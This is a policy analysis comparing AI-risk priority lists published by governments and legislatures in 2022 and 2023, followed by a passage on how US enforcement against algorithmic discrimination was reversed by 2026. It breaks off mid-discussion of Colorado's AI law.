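# Early regulator priority lists as forecasts of AI policy

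## What is a regulator's priority list, and why might it foretell later policy?

A priority list is a public document in which a government body names the risks it considers most important. Governments have long published such lists on subjects like job discrimination and new legislation. In 2022 and 2023, agencies, ministries, parliamentary committees and international organisations published a series of them about artificial intelligence (AI). If officials tend to act later on the risks they name, these lists are early, easily obtained evidence of future enforcement and law.

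Regulators do not always act on their stated priorities. In April 2023, the heads of four US agencies pledged to use their combined powers against biased automated systems in *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems* (Chopra, Clarke and colleagues). One of those agencies was the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates lending. Three years later, under new leadership, the CFPB dropped disparate impact from its credit rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). Disparate impact is the legal theory that a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, even without proof of intent. It was the main theory available against biased software, because a scoring model has no motives to prove.

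### Five kinds of list

An enforcement plan commits an agency more than any other kind of priority list, at least internally. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, issues one every few years. It released the plan for fiscal years 2024 to 2028 on 21 September 2023 (SHRM, *EEOC Releases Strategic Enforcement Plan*, 2023). The EEOC's *Strategic Enforcement Plan 2024–2028* listed AI hiring tools under its first heading, recruitment and hiring. It also listed technology-related discrimination under "emerging and developing issues", a category the commissioners could add to or cut without waiting for the next plan. Under the plan, promising complaints that raised a listed priority should get priority handling, and the agency's lawyers should favour such cases when choosing whom to sue.

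Mayer Brown's *EEOC Releases New National Enforcement Plan, Reorienting Agency Priorities* (2026) points out that the commissioners' plan directs staff, but only Congress can amend the discrimination statutes. A later commission can also discard the plan, as one did in June 2026.

A joint statement looks weightier because several agencies sign it, but it binds them less. The CFPB announced the April 2023 document as a joint pledge, but the signatories said in a closing note that it had no direct legal effect and created no new rights or obligations. They put their reputations behind the pledge but assigned no staff to it.

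Committee reports are written by legislators outside the government. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023) lists twelve "challenges" for AI governance, from bias, privacy and copyright to an "existential challenge", the possibility that AI threatens human life. The committee asked for a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the next King's Speech, the address in which the monarch reads out the government's legislative programme. Such a committee can only ask for legislation and expect a reply. According to UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, the committee published its report on 31 August 2023 and the government responded on 16 November. The King's Speech, delivered nine days before the response, did not include the bill.

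Sets of principles describe good conduct, so the reader has to infer the feared harm. The best-known American example is the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, published in October 2022. The National Law Review reproduced its statement that it was "non-binding" and did not constitute US government policy. The British government's white paper of March 2023 similarly offered five principles for existing regulators to interpret sector by sector, at first without legislation.

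International questionnaires require the least commitment from governments of any kind of priority list. In 2023 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, asked the G7 governments which risks of generative AI concerned them most and published their answers, which committed them to nothing. The one advantage for a forecaster over other kinds of list is that every government answered the same question.

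### From attention to binding law

A risk on a regulator's priority list has reached the stage of getting officials' attention. In *Punctuations and Turning Points in British Politics*, Jennings and John use the standard definition of the policy agenda as the problems to which officials and people close to them "are paying some serious attention at any given time".

Guidance goes a step further, with an agency explaining how it interprets an existing law. In May 2022 the CFPB advised lenders that an algorithm's complexity does not excuse them from explaining why they refused someone credit.

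An enforcement action is a formal step against a named party, such as a complaint, order, settlement or fine. Before the joint statement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, had ordered firms to destroy algorithms trained on data they should not have collected.

Binding law means a statute or regulation with legal force. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) qualifies, although it removed a protection. A government can therefore reach this stage to undo what an earlier government did.

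Many risks never reach enforcement because each stage has new requirements. A regulator can draw attention to a risk with a speech or a paragraph, but guidance requires a statute to interpret and an agency head willing to sign, and enforcement requires a defendant, evidence and lawyers, all of them scarce. The EEOC receives on average more than 80,000 formal complaints and 250,000 inquiries a year, according to its *National Enforcement Plan* (2026), far more than it can pursue equally. For most kinds of case, it must also investigate, find reasonable cause and attempt a confidential settlement before it may sue a private employer. Cases about hiring software are also harder to start, because the rejected applicant has to suspect the software.

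Binding law requires a legislative majority or a formal rulemaking, and courts can still overturn it. The CFPB proposed its credit rule in November 2025, published it in April 2026 and put it into effect on 21 July. On 29 October two community organisations sued to overturn it (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

The stages need not come in this order. American agencies could act against biased hiring or lending software without waiting for Congress, because Congress had outlawed discrimination in employment in 1964 and in credit in 1974. This was the signatories' main argument in the joint statement. But no British or American regulator in 2023 had a statute on the loss of human control over AI, the Commons committee's "existential challenge", so legislation would have to come before the first case. A single list can therefore include both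 risks that regulators can already act on and risks that need new legislation, without distinguishing between them.

An early concern has persisted if officials still pursue it in the same terms, and has changed form if they pursue it in different terms, for instance under another law or on behalf of other victims. It has lapsed if they no longer pursue it, even if they still mention it in speeches. A concern can lapse in one office and persist in another, so any judgment about it has to name the office. On the day the CFPB published its final rule, New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that credit decisions with unequal effects might still be unlawful in that state, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

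### Why a list might predict, and why it might not

A priority list may forecast later policy because a government can pass only so many bills in a session and an agency can bring only so many cases. Choosing one priority leaves less room for others, so the choice shows something about intent. Jennings and John use the Queen's Speech, in which the previous British monarch set out the government's programme, as a measure of government priorities partly for this reason.

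A priority list can also help bring about what it predicts, because agencies use it to assign staff and money. Once the EEOC's commissioners told investigators to prioritize complaints about AI in hiring, such cases became more likely, whether or not the underlying problem was growing.

A priority list may also reflect the demands of outside groups. The EEOC heard 35 witnesses and received 48 comments on a published draft before it settled its 2023 plan. The Commons committee took more than 100 written submissions. The unions, civil-rights groups and companies behind those submissions remain active after ministers and commissioners leave, and can take the same demands to a court or a state legislature. To the extent that a list records these demands, its priorities should outlast the terms of the officials who signed it.

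A list may, however, be mostly symbolic. Officials give up little by naming a risk in a document that disclaims legal effect, as the Blueprint and the joint statement do, so the scarcity argument doesn't apply. This objection is strong for principles and joint statements but very weak for enforcement plans. A reader can tell how far it applies by checking whether a document assigns staff, sets a deadline or relies on a statute.

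The officials who write priority lists eventually leave office. All four signatories of the joint statement had left by mid-February 2025, within weeks of the change of president. The EEOC's June 2026 replacement plan does not mention AI or automated tools, and it commits the commission to using its enforcement discretion to advance the administration's policy objectives. If the commission does this, an EEOC list now forecasts policy for as long as the current administration lasts.

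Events also shape these lists. The Commons committee opened its inquiry on 20 October 2022. About six weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by the following summer the members were writing that the speed of AI development had surprised well-informed observers. If the committee had finished its list in November 2022, it would very likely have written a different one.

### Four ideas about how agendas change

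Political scientists have studied for half a century why governments take up some problems and drop others.

John Kingdon, in a 1984 book on the US federal government, argued that three streams run largely independently: problems that demand attention, solutions that specialists have ready, and politics, meaning elections, appointments and the public mood. Policy changes when the three meet, often briefly. The EEOC's plan is a small example. The commission had a problem in employers' growing use of AI, and a solution in the draft plan it published in January 2023. It adopted the final version that September, two months after a Senate confirmation restored a 3–2 Democratic majority among the commissioners, as HR Dive reported. The timing fits Kingdon's account, though it does not prove that the AI item needed the majority. A priority list can show forecasters problems and sometimes solutions,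 but it is poor evidence about the politics to come.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to explain why policy barely changes for decades and then shifts suddenly. In their model, as Jennings and John summarise it, a small community of officials and interest groups controls most issues, and its shared definition of the problem dampens pressure for change. Stability ends when that control breaks down, or when someone redefines the issue and presidents or legislatures take it up. Attention then attracts more attention until policy settles into a new stable state. The credit rule that lenders' algorithms had to satisfy fits the pattern. The rule's ban on unequal effects dated from 1977 and stood largely unchanged until 2026, according to the NCLC, a consumer-law group that opposed the change. The push to remove it came from the White House, in an executive order of April 2025.

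Jennings and John tested the model on British programme speeches from 1940 to 2005. They found that shifts in attention between topics were punctuated, meaning that most year-to-year changes were tiny but very large ones happened more often than they would under a bell curve. A forecast that next year's priorities will match this year's will therefore usually be right but occasionally badly wrong. Jennings and John report turning points in 1964, when the governing party changed, and in 1991, when it did not. They report none in 1979, when Margaret Thatcher took office, so a new government does not always bring a new agenda, at least in Britain.

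In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs proposed that public attention to a problem follows a cycle. People discover the problem with alarm and assume it can be solved quickly, then lose interest as they learn what a solution would cost. The Commons committee's report shows signs of the discovery phase. Its members opened it with a paragraph written by ChatGPT and warned that, without rapid effort, other jurisdictions would set the rules. Priority lists written in this phase probably overstate how much attention will follow. But Downs also noted that the agencies and programmes governments create at the peak of attention tend to outlast public interest.

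In the 1990s, Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, which are sudden, uncommon and visibly harmful incidents, such as oil spills and earthquakes, that officials and the public learn of at the same time. Such an event can move a problem up the agenda within days, and it strengthens groups already demanding action. ChatGPT's release is an imperfect AI example. It was sudden and everyone learned of it at once, but it injured nobody and mainly drew attention to the possibility of later harm. Focusing events are the hardest part of the record to forecast from priority lists, because officials can name a category of harm in advance but can't predict when it will cause a scandal.

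### The period under comparison

The lists date from January 2022 to December 2023, and the outcomes run to 6 December 2026, so a named risk had between three and five years to become a case or a law. That is plenty of time for guidance and enforcement but a short time for legislation. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before any of these lists appeared. European officials who named a risk the bill already covered were partly describing a law in progress, so they deserve less credit for foresight.

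The period also includes only one change of party in the White House, in January 2025, and one in Downing Street, in July 2024. Much of what happened to the American lists came after January 2025, so the effect of a change of party cannot be separated from the effect of this particular administration. Several outcomes also remain open. For example, the court in Massachusetts could restore the credit rule that the CFPB removed, which would put a lapsed concern back in force at that agency.

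## What did regulators and legislatures name as the main AI risks in 2022 and 2023?

In early 2022, officials' lists focused on software that ranks, scores and recommends. After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, officials also had to consider software that writes, and several new concerns appeared on the lists within months. The fourteen documents below are in roughly chronological order, starting with one from China that was already law.

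### Before ChatGPT

On 1 March 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and three other agencies brought into force rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which videos, news and products an app shows each user. The first articles cover content and require platforms to promote "mainstream" values. Later articles bar companies from designing these algorithms to cause addiction or overspending, and from using customers' habits to charge them more. Companies must let users switch personalised recommendations off. Separate articles protect minors, older people and gig workers whose orders, pay and hours are set by an algorithm. Any company whose algorithm could sway public opinion must also register it with the authorities.

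In the United States, the first list of the period came from Congress. A spending law of December 2020 told the FTC to study whether AI could find and remove a long list of online harms, including scams, election disinformation, child sexual abuse, revenge pornography, illegal opioid sales and deepfakes, which are fabricated images, audio or video of real people. The FTC replied in June 2022 with *Combatting Online Harms Through Innovation*, a nonbinding report that its commissioners approved by four votes to one. The FTC warned Congress against relying on AI for this job, arguing that the tools were often inaccurate, could discriminate against vulnerable groups, and gave companies a reason to collect more personal data.

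The White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy published its non-binding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights on 4 October 2022. Its five principles were safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination (unjustified worse treatment of a protected group that results from an automated system), data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. Most of its examples came from hiring, housing, medicine and policing. The blueprint mentioned sexual deepfakes before ChatGPT was released, but only as an example under safe systems. It described "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of women into fake nudes without their consent.

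China issued its second set of rules on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release, and they took effect on 10 January 2023. They govern what Chinese officials call "deep synthesis", software that generates or edits text, voices, faces and video. Providers must label synthetic material that could mislead the public, verify their users' identities and require users to get consent from anyone whose face or voice they edit. Nobody may use the technology to make or spread fake news. The definition includes question-and-answer dialogue, so the rules also cover chatbots.

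The European Union's lists were amendments to the AI Act, a bill the European Commission proposed in 2021. The proposal sorted uses of AI into tiers by risk. It would ban a few, such as social scoring, in which an authority rates people by their behaviour and treats them accordingly. It classed many uses in eight areas as high-risk: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, policing, migration, and the courts. Suppliers of those systems would have to check their data for bias, keep records and allow for human oversight. Makers of chatbots and deepfakes would mainly have to disclose that a machine was involved, and all other uses would face no new duties.

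The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its version of the AI Act on 6 December 2022. Ministers extended the ban on social scoring to private companies. They added life and health insurance to the list of high-risk uses and removed three uses by police and border authorities, including crime analytics. They also added a category for general-purpose AI, which the Commission's proposal had not covered, but left the Commission to decide later how the high-risk duties would apply to it. They had negotiated almost all of this before ChatGPT came out.

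The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards laboratory, published its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023. Congress had ordered it, and companies could choose whether to use it. NIST described seven qualities of a trustworthy system: valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable, privacy-enhanced, and fair. It also advised organisations to halt development where "catastrophic risks are present". This is an early American mention of catastrophic risk, though it appears as advice to managers and not among the seven qualities.

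### From March to September 2023

The British white paper of 29 March 2023 set out five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. Ministers promised to introduce a statutory duty on regulators to have regard to these principles "when parliamentary time allows". They also planned a register of AI risks across the economy, with a draft to appear after a year or more. The white paper's examples of harm were more specific than its principles, and included pornographic deepfakes and an AI assistant that recommends a dangerous activity to a user, who is hurt trying it.

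In a joint statement on 25 April 2023, four American agencies named three sources of discrimination: skewed data, opaque models, and developers who do not understand how customers will use their products. According to the CFPB's announcement, Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, said AI could "turbocharge fraud and automate discrimination", and Kristen Clarke of the Justice Department was concerned about landlords, banks, employers and social media platforms. The CFPB's concerns went furthest beyond bias. It had already declared that companies choosing whom to show financial advertisements could be liable under consumer law, and it worried that AI might obscure important features of a loan or account. It also gave priority to biased home valuations and "digital redlining", the exclusion of neighbourhoods or groups by digital means.

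The EEOC's plan of 21 September 2023 was the narrowest list. Its AI item covered software that targets job advertisements, recruits applicants or helps to choose among them, whether the software excludes a protected group on purpose or only has an adverse effect on it. The plan also listed online application systems that people with disabilities struggle to use. Neither of these two documents mentions copyright, mass unemployment or catastrophe, although both appeared well after ChatGPT. Both were limited to laws that the agencies could already enforce.

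The European Parliament adopted its version of the AI Act on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Members voted to ban live facial recognition in public places, predictive policing that relies on profiling, and the scraping of faces from the internet to build databases. They also voted to ban emotion recognition at work, in schools, in policing and at borders. They classed systems meant to influence voters and the recommendation algorithms of the largest social media platforms as high-risk.

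The Parliament's text also introduced duties for developers of foundation models. Malgieri and Kamath (2023), in *Generative AI*, describe these as models trained on broad data at scale and adaptable to many tasks. Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Developers of generative models would also have to disclose that content was machine-generated, guard against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. Six months earlier, the Council had included none of these last three duties for developers of generative models.

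On 21 June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader of the US Senate, presented his SAFE Innovation framework, named for security, accountability, foundations and explainability. Security covered foreign adversaries and job losses, and accountability covered misinformation, bias, copyright and liability. Foundations covered elections, democratic values and the danger that the Chinese government would write the world's rules for AI. Schumer set out the framework in a speech and an outline, and it had no legal effect.

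Schumer followed it with nine closed-door forums for senators between 13 September and 6 December 2023. The first was a general session, and the rest covered innovation, the workforce, high-impact uses, elections and democracy, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, "doomsday scenarios", and national security. Before the doomsday session, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 and 28 governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, both partly about the most capable models.

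China's third set of rules, on generative AI, took effect on 15 August 2023, as Malgieri and Kamath note. Companies that offer generative AI services to the Chinese public must keep the output in line with "core socialist values" and free of incitement against the state. They must also guard against discrimination, respect intellectual property in their training data, protect personal information, improve accuracy, and prevent minors from becoming over-reliant on or addicted to the services.

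### The Commons committee's twelve challenges

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published the most varied list of the period on 31 August 2023. It named twelve challenges, without ranking them, and told the government to address them all. It justified the urgency by citing social media, which had spread for some twenty years before governments took serious steps against its harms.

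Five of the twelve describe harm to people. Two of these, bias and privacy, overlapped in the evidence on police facial recognition. London's Metropolitan Police had used live facial recognition six times in 2023, including at the coronation, with four correct alerts, no false ones and two arrests. The National Physical Laboratory had tested the software and found that it became biased against black people when operators set a low threshold for a match. The gap in false matches became statistically significant below 0.6. The laboratory's scientist believed that the police had stayed above those settings, but Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, said the force had gone as low as 0.55 in 2017 and 2018.

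The misrepresentation challenge is the danger that people will use AI to fake someone's behaviour, opinions or character. The members gave elections, damaged reputations and fraud at banks that identify callers by voice as examples. They did not mention sexual images. On employment, the government's former chief scientific adviser, Sir Patrick Vallance, compared AI's likely effect to that of the industrial revolution. Other witnesses were calmer. The head of the actors' union Equity, for example, expected new kinds of work as well as job losses.

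The committee listed a fifth harm, the existential challenge, with considerable doubt and without endorsing it. It wrote that "some people" saw a threat to human life, and that governance should protect national security in case they were right. Matt Clifford, an adviser to the government, had said that within two years AI could pose threats that "kill many humans, not all humans". The researchers Jess Whittlestone and Richard Moulange had suggested more specific routes to disaster, including new biological or chemical weapons and the undermining of nuclear deterrence. Meta's Joelle Pineau, however, complained that the subject left no room for rational discussion of anything else, and the government's white paper had called such risks "high impact but low probability". Earlier in the same report, the committee had warned against seeing AI as creating sentient machines that improve themselves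 and make independent decisions.

Three more challenges concern who gets to build AI. A few organisations hold most of the large datasets and most of the computing power, which the members listed as two separate challenges. The third is the trade-off between open and proprietary code. Open code encourages innovation and scrutiny, while proprietary code makes harms easier to regulate but concentrates market power. OpenAI, for example, had cited both competition and safety when it withheld details of GPT-4.

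Another three challenges are unsettled legal questions. The black box challenge is that some models cannot explain their results, and witnesses said that better-performing models tend to be harder to explain. On copyright, the government had proposed letting developers mine protected text and data for any purpose, but withdrew the proposal in February 2023 after creative industries objected. Officials were trying to broker a voluntary code instead. The liability challenge is how to divide responsibility among developers, suppliers and users when someone does harm with AI. The remaining challenge is international coordination, which is needed to solve the others.

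Half of the items on the committee's list are policy problems with no obvious victim. It is hard to say what law or case would count as acting on "access to compute", while a law against biased hiring software is easy to recognise.

### What worried the G7 governments

In June 2023, Japan, which chaired the G7 that year, sent the other members a questionnaire about generative AI, and the OECD analysed the answers. *AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト* (上河辺, 2023), a Japanese survey of international rule-making, reports that every respondent named disinformation and the manipulation of opinion that goes with it as a risk. Most also named intellectual property infringement and threats to privacy.

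Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, cited the results in Parliament on 25 October 2023. He said disinformation had worried the G7's ministers most, followed by copyright, privacy, and exaggerated bias and discrimination (openparliament.ca, 2023). He was arguing for his own field, but his order fits the Japanese account. The OECD's *The future of artificial intelligence* (2024) lists the same top three and describes them as major threats "in the near term". A government could therefore have ranked disinformation first and still worried more about what AI might do in ten years.

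The leaders had also suggested topics for discussion at their summit in May 2023, before anyone filled in the questionnaire. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, quoted the topics as governance, intellectual property, transparency, foreign information manipulation including disinformation, and responsible use. These covered disinformation and copyright but not privacy, so privacy's place in the top three is probably better evidence of what governments worried about without prompting. The OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) presents the results only as a snapshot of trends in the first half of that year.

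The G7 digital ministers met by video on 7 September 2023 and listed key concerns from the report: transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, and security and safety (G7, 2023). Although governments had ranked everyday harms highest, the ministers promised guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop "advanced AI systems", meaning the most capable models. The draft principles included safety measures before release, protection against insider threats, and watermarks or other ways to identify AI-made content.

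### The lists compared

The table lists a risk for a document only if the risk appears there as a principle, heading, rule or stated concern, not just in an illustration or passing remark. "Opacity" means that people cannot tell how or when a system affects them. "Advanced-AI risk" means the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, including misuse and loss of human control.

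| List, date and status | Bias | Opacity | Privacy or surveillance | Fakes or disinformation | Copyright | Manipulation or addiction | Job loss | Advanced-AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, recommendation rules, March 2022 (binding) | Pricing only | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| FTC report to Congress, June 2022 (advice) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, October 2022 (non-binding) | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
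| China, synthetic media rules, November 2022 (binding) | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| EU Council text, December 2022 (draft law) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| NIST framework, January 2023 (voluntary) | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| UK white paper, March 2023 (non-statutory) | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Four-agency joint statement, April 2023 (no legal effect) | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | – |
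| European Parliament text, June 2023 (draft law) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Schumer's framework and forums, June to December 2023 (no legal effect) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| China, generative AI rules, August 2023 (binding) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, August 2023 (recommendations) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
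| G7 ministers, September 2023 (political statement) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| EEOC plan, September 2023 (directs staff) | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Bias and opacity each appear in twelve of the fourteen documents, and privacy in eleven, but the documents differ in what they mean by bias and how much priority they give it. American agencies meant unequal treatment by race, sex, disability and similar traits, which the law already prohibited. The Chinese recommendation rules address unequal prices for loyal customers. Bias was the main subject for the American agencies, while the G7 governments ranked it fourth, according to Dufresne.

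Much of that difference comes from how officials described the problem, which determines who counts as a victim, who must answer for the harm and which law applies. The four agencies wrote about "automated systems" that decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, where discrimination is the obvious danger. The G7 governments answered a question about generative AI, where the obvious danger is false content. Reading the two documents as competing estimates of the same risk exaggerates how much governments disagreed.

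Copyright shows the effect of ChatGPT most clearly. None of the first six documents in the table names it, but five of the remaining eight do. Job loss and advanced-AI risk also appear only from June 2023. A change of authors explains part of this, since legislators and ministers, who are free to choose their topics, wrote more of the later documents. But the same pattern holds where the author or the text stayed the same. The CAC required respect for intellectual property in training data in 2023, but its 2022 rules for recommendation algorithms had no such requirement. The Parliament's version of the AI Act included a copyright duty that the Council's earlier version lacked. Events probably added to the pressure. The OECD found that press reports of incidents and hazards involving generative AI had risen steeply since 2022.

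Only Schumer and the Commons committee gave job loss or advanced-AI risk a heading of its own, and both named the two together. The committee hedged so much that a stricter reader might not count it. Even if we include it, and add NIST for its remark about catastrophic risks and the white paper for its comment on probability, ten of the fourteen documents did not name advanced-AI risk. In November 2023, Malgieri and Kamath described a split between an "existential risk" camp, mainly in the technology industry, and scholars and activists who wanted attention on immediate harms to democracy and human rights. Judging by these lists, the second camp had much more influence on regulators, and the first had just begun to reach legislators.

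Sexual deepfakes have no column because no document gave them their own heading. But Congress had put deepfakes and revenge pornography on the FTC's list, and the Blueprint and the white paper used fake sexual images as examples. Officials knew about the harm but placed it under safety or human rights.

Companion chatbots, which simulate friendship, romance or emotional support, appear on none of the fourteen lists, although people were already using them. The nearest entries are China's article on addicted minors, the EU's proposed ban on systems that exploit children's vulnerabilities, and the white paper's reckless AI assistant. The CFPB promised a paper on chatbots for the spring of 2023, but it worried that they would get between customers and their banks.

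## What became of algorithmic discrimination, the leading concern of US agencies?

Algorithmic discrimination is no longer a priority at any of the four US agencies that pledged in April 2023 to fight it. Private lawsuits, several states and the EU's AI Act still address it, though the EU has postponed the relevant part of the Act. Colorado, the first state to legislate broadly on the subject, has replaced a duty to prevent discrimination with rights to notice, explanation and appeal. Most of the legal dispute has been about disparate impact, meaning liability for unequal effects.

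### How applicants prove disparate impact

Suppose a company's software screens 200 men and 200 women for a job and passes 100 of the men and 60 of the women. The pass rates are 50% and 30%, so the women's rate is 60% of the men's. Under guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 80% generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

Courts also ask whether chance could explain the gap. In groups of this size, a gap of 20 percentage points is about four standard deviations from zero, and courts usually treat two or three as enough. If the software had screened only 20 men and 20 women and each group's pass rate had stayed the same, the gap would be about 1.3 standard deviations, and the applicants would have a weak case.

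A company whose hiring software produces unequal results can defend it by proving that the software measures something the job requires. The applicants can still win if they show that the company refused to adopt an equally effective method with less unequal results. According to Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*, the Supreme Court first recognised this theory, called disparate impact, in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and Congress added it to Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, in 1991. One practice at issue in *Griggs* was requiring a high-school diploma, which is also the example in Taft's *Executive Order 14281*.

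When hiring or lending software discriminates, it usually does so without anyone intending it, and possibly without anyone knowing. Few developers feed race or sex into a model, but a model trained on a firm's past hires can give weight to a college, a postcode or a gap in employment, any of which may correlate with race or sex. Rejected applicants see only their own result, while the employer or its supplier holds the pass rates. Getting and analyzing them usually takes a subpoena and a statistician, which a federal agency can provide much more easily than an applicant can.

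### The federal cases that followed the pledge

Between the pledge and the change of president in January 2025, only three federal enforcement actions appear to have concerned bias in software. None depended on disparate impact.

In August 2023 iTutorGroup, which hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China, agreed to pay $365,000 to settle an EEOC lawsuit. The EEOC alleged that the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, turning away more than 200 qualified people. One applicant discovered this by applying again with a later date of birth and getting an interview. Many reports described the settlement as the agency's first over AI, but the software was applying an age limit that somebody had chosen, which is intentional discrimination. The EEOC had also filed the suit in May 2022, almost a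 year before the pledge.

The FTC's December 2023 case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, was closer to what the signatories had described. The FTC said that the company had used facial recognition from 2012 to 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters, that the software had produced thousands of false matches, and that staff had followed, searched or accused innocent customers. False matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance. The FTC did not need a discrimination statute because it charged the company with an unfair practice under consumer law, and it treated the unequal errors as part of the injury.

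The third case, which the FTC brought in December 2024, was narrower. The agency charged IntelliVision, a facial-recognition developer, with deception for advertising its software as free of racial and gender bias without the evidence to support the claim.

The agencies also took steps short of enforcement. In May 2023 the EEOC published guidance on applying the 80% comparison to hiring software, and warned employers that they could be liable for software made by a supplier. The CFPB came closest to a disparate-impact action against an algorithm. In January 2025 it reported that its examiners had found lenders' scoring models producing worse results for Black and Hispanic applicants, and had told the lenders to look for less discriminatory versions. Such examinations are confidential, so the bureau named no lender. The EEOC also keeps its investigations confidential and may have had others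 under way. Even so, three cases in 21 months is a small number after a pledge by four agencies, and at least two of them concerned conduct that predated the pledge.

### The federal reversal

The EEOC removed its AI guidance from its website within days of the inauguration in January 2025. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the agency also dropped a 2022 document on AI tools and disability law and lost many of its statisticians and labour economists. Without these staff, the EEOC would struggle to bring a case like the hiring example even if its leaders wanted to.

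On 23 April 2025, almost two years after the pledge, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which declared a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". According to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump’s Executive Order*, the agencies he told to stop giving such cases priority included the Justice Department, the EEOC, the FTC and the CFPB, the four that had signed the pledge. Trump also withdrew presidential approval from the disparate-impact rules under Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money, and the Justice Department repealed its own version of those rules that December. According to the National Association of Realtors, he also told the attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact laws.

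The order removed the agencies' main means of challenging hiring software, though it did not mention such software. On 15 September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close, by the end of the month, all pending charges based solely on unintentional discrimination, with limited exceptions. Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025) reported that staff were to send the workers "right to sue" letters by 31 October. Each worker then had 90 days to file a federal lawsuit. Workers who also alleged intentional discrimination could keep their charges open, according to the legal publisher Mondaq.

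The CFPB took longer because it had to change a regulation. Its rule of 22 April 2026 removed the "effects test" from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. The bureau now holds that the act does not authorise disparate-impact liability, a position it had never taken before, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and restricts special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups.

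The administration's main argument is constitutional. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) argues that disparate-impact liability forces employers and lenders to adopt race-oriented policies to rebalance outcomes, and so violates the guarantee of equal treatment. Justice Antonin Scalia raised the same conflict in a 2009 Supreme Court opinion. The argument has some force for software, because a company liable for unequal pass rates may find it cheapest to adjust scores until the rates match.

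The Leadership Conference, a coalition of civil-rights groups, replies that the order misunderstands the law. An employer may keep a test with unequal results if the job requires what it measures, and since 1991 Title VII has barred employers from adjusting scores or setting different cut-offs by race or sex. Congress also wrote disparate impact into Title VII, so a president can stop agencies from enforcing it but cannot repeal it. A harder question is whether an employer treats applicants by race when it compares several models and picks the one with the least unequal results. Critics of disparate impact say it does, while defenders answer that every applicant still faces the same model.

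The CFPB's argument depends on the wording of the credit law. According to Winthrop & Weinstine (2026), the bureau noted that the Supreme Court has never held that every discrimination statute allows disparate-impact claims. In past cases the justices have looked for language about effects, which Title VII has and the credit act lacks. However, the old regulation stated that Congress had intended an effects test, citing *Griggs*. Greenberg Traurig thought it unclear whether courts would accept the bureau's reading, and the community organisations' lawsuit in Massachusetts may settle the question.

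### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's legislators had gone further than any federal agency by requiring companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination before anyone complained. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed their bill, SB 24-205, in May 2024. It covered AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about matters such as a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Developers of these systems and the "deployers" who use them would have to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, including unintentional disparate impact. Developers would have to tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a system had discriminated or was likely to, and each violation carried a penalty of $20,000, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*.

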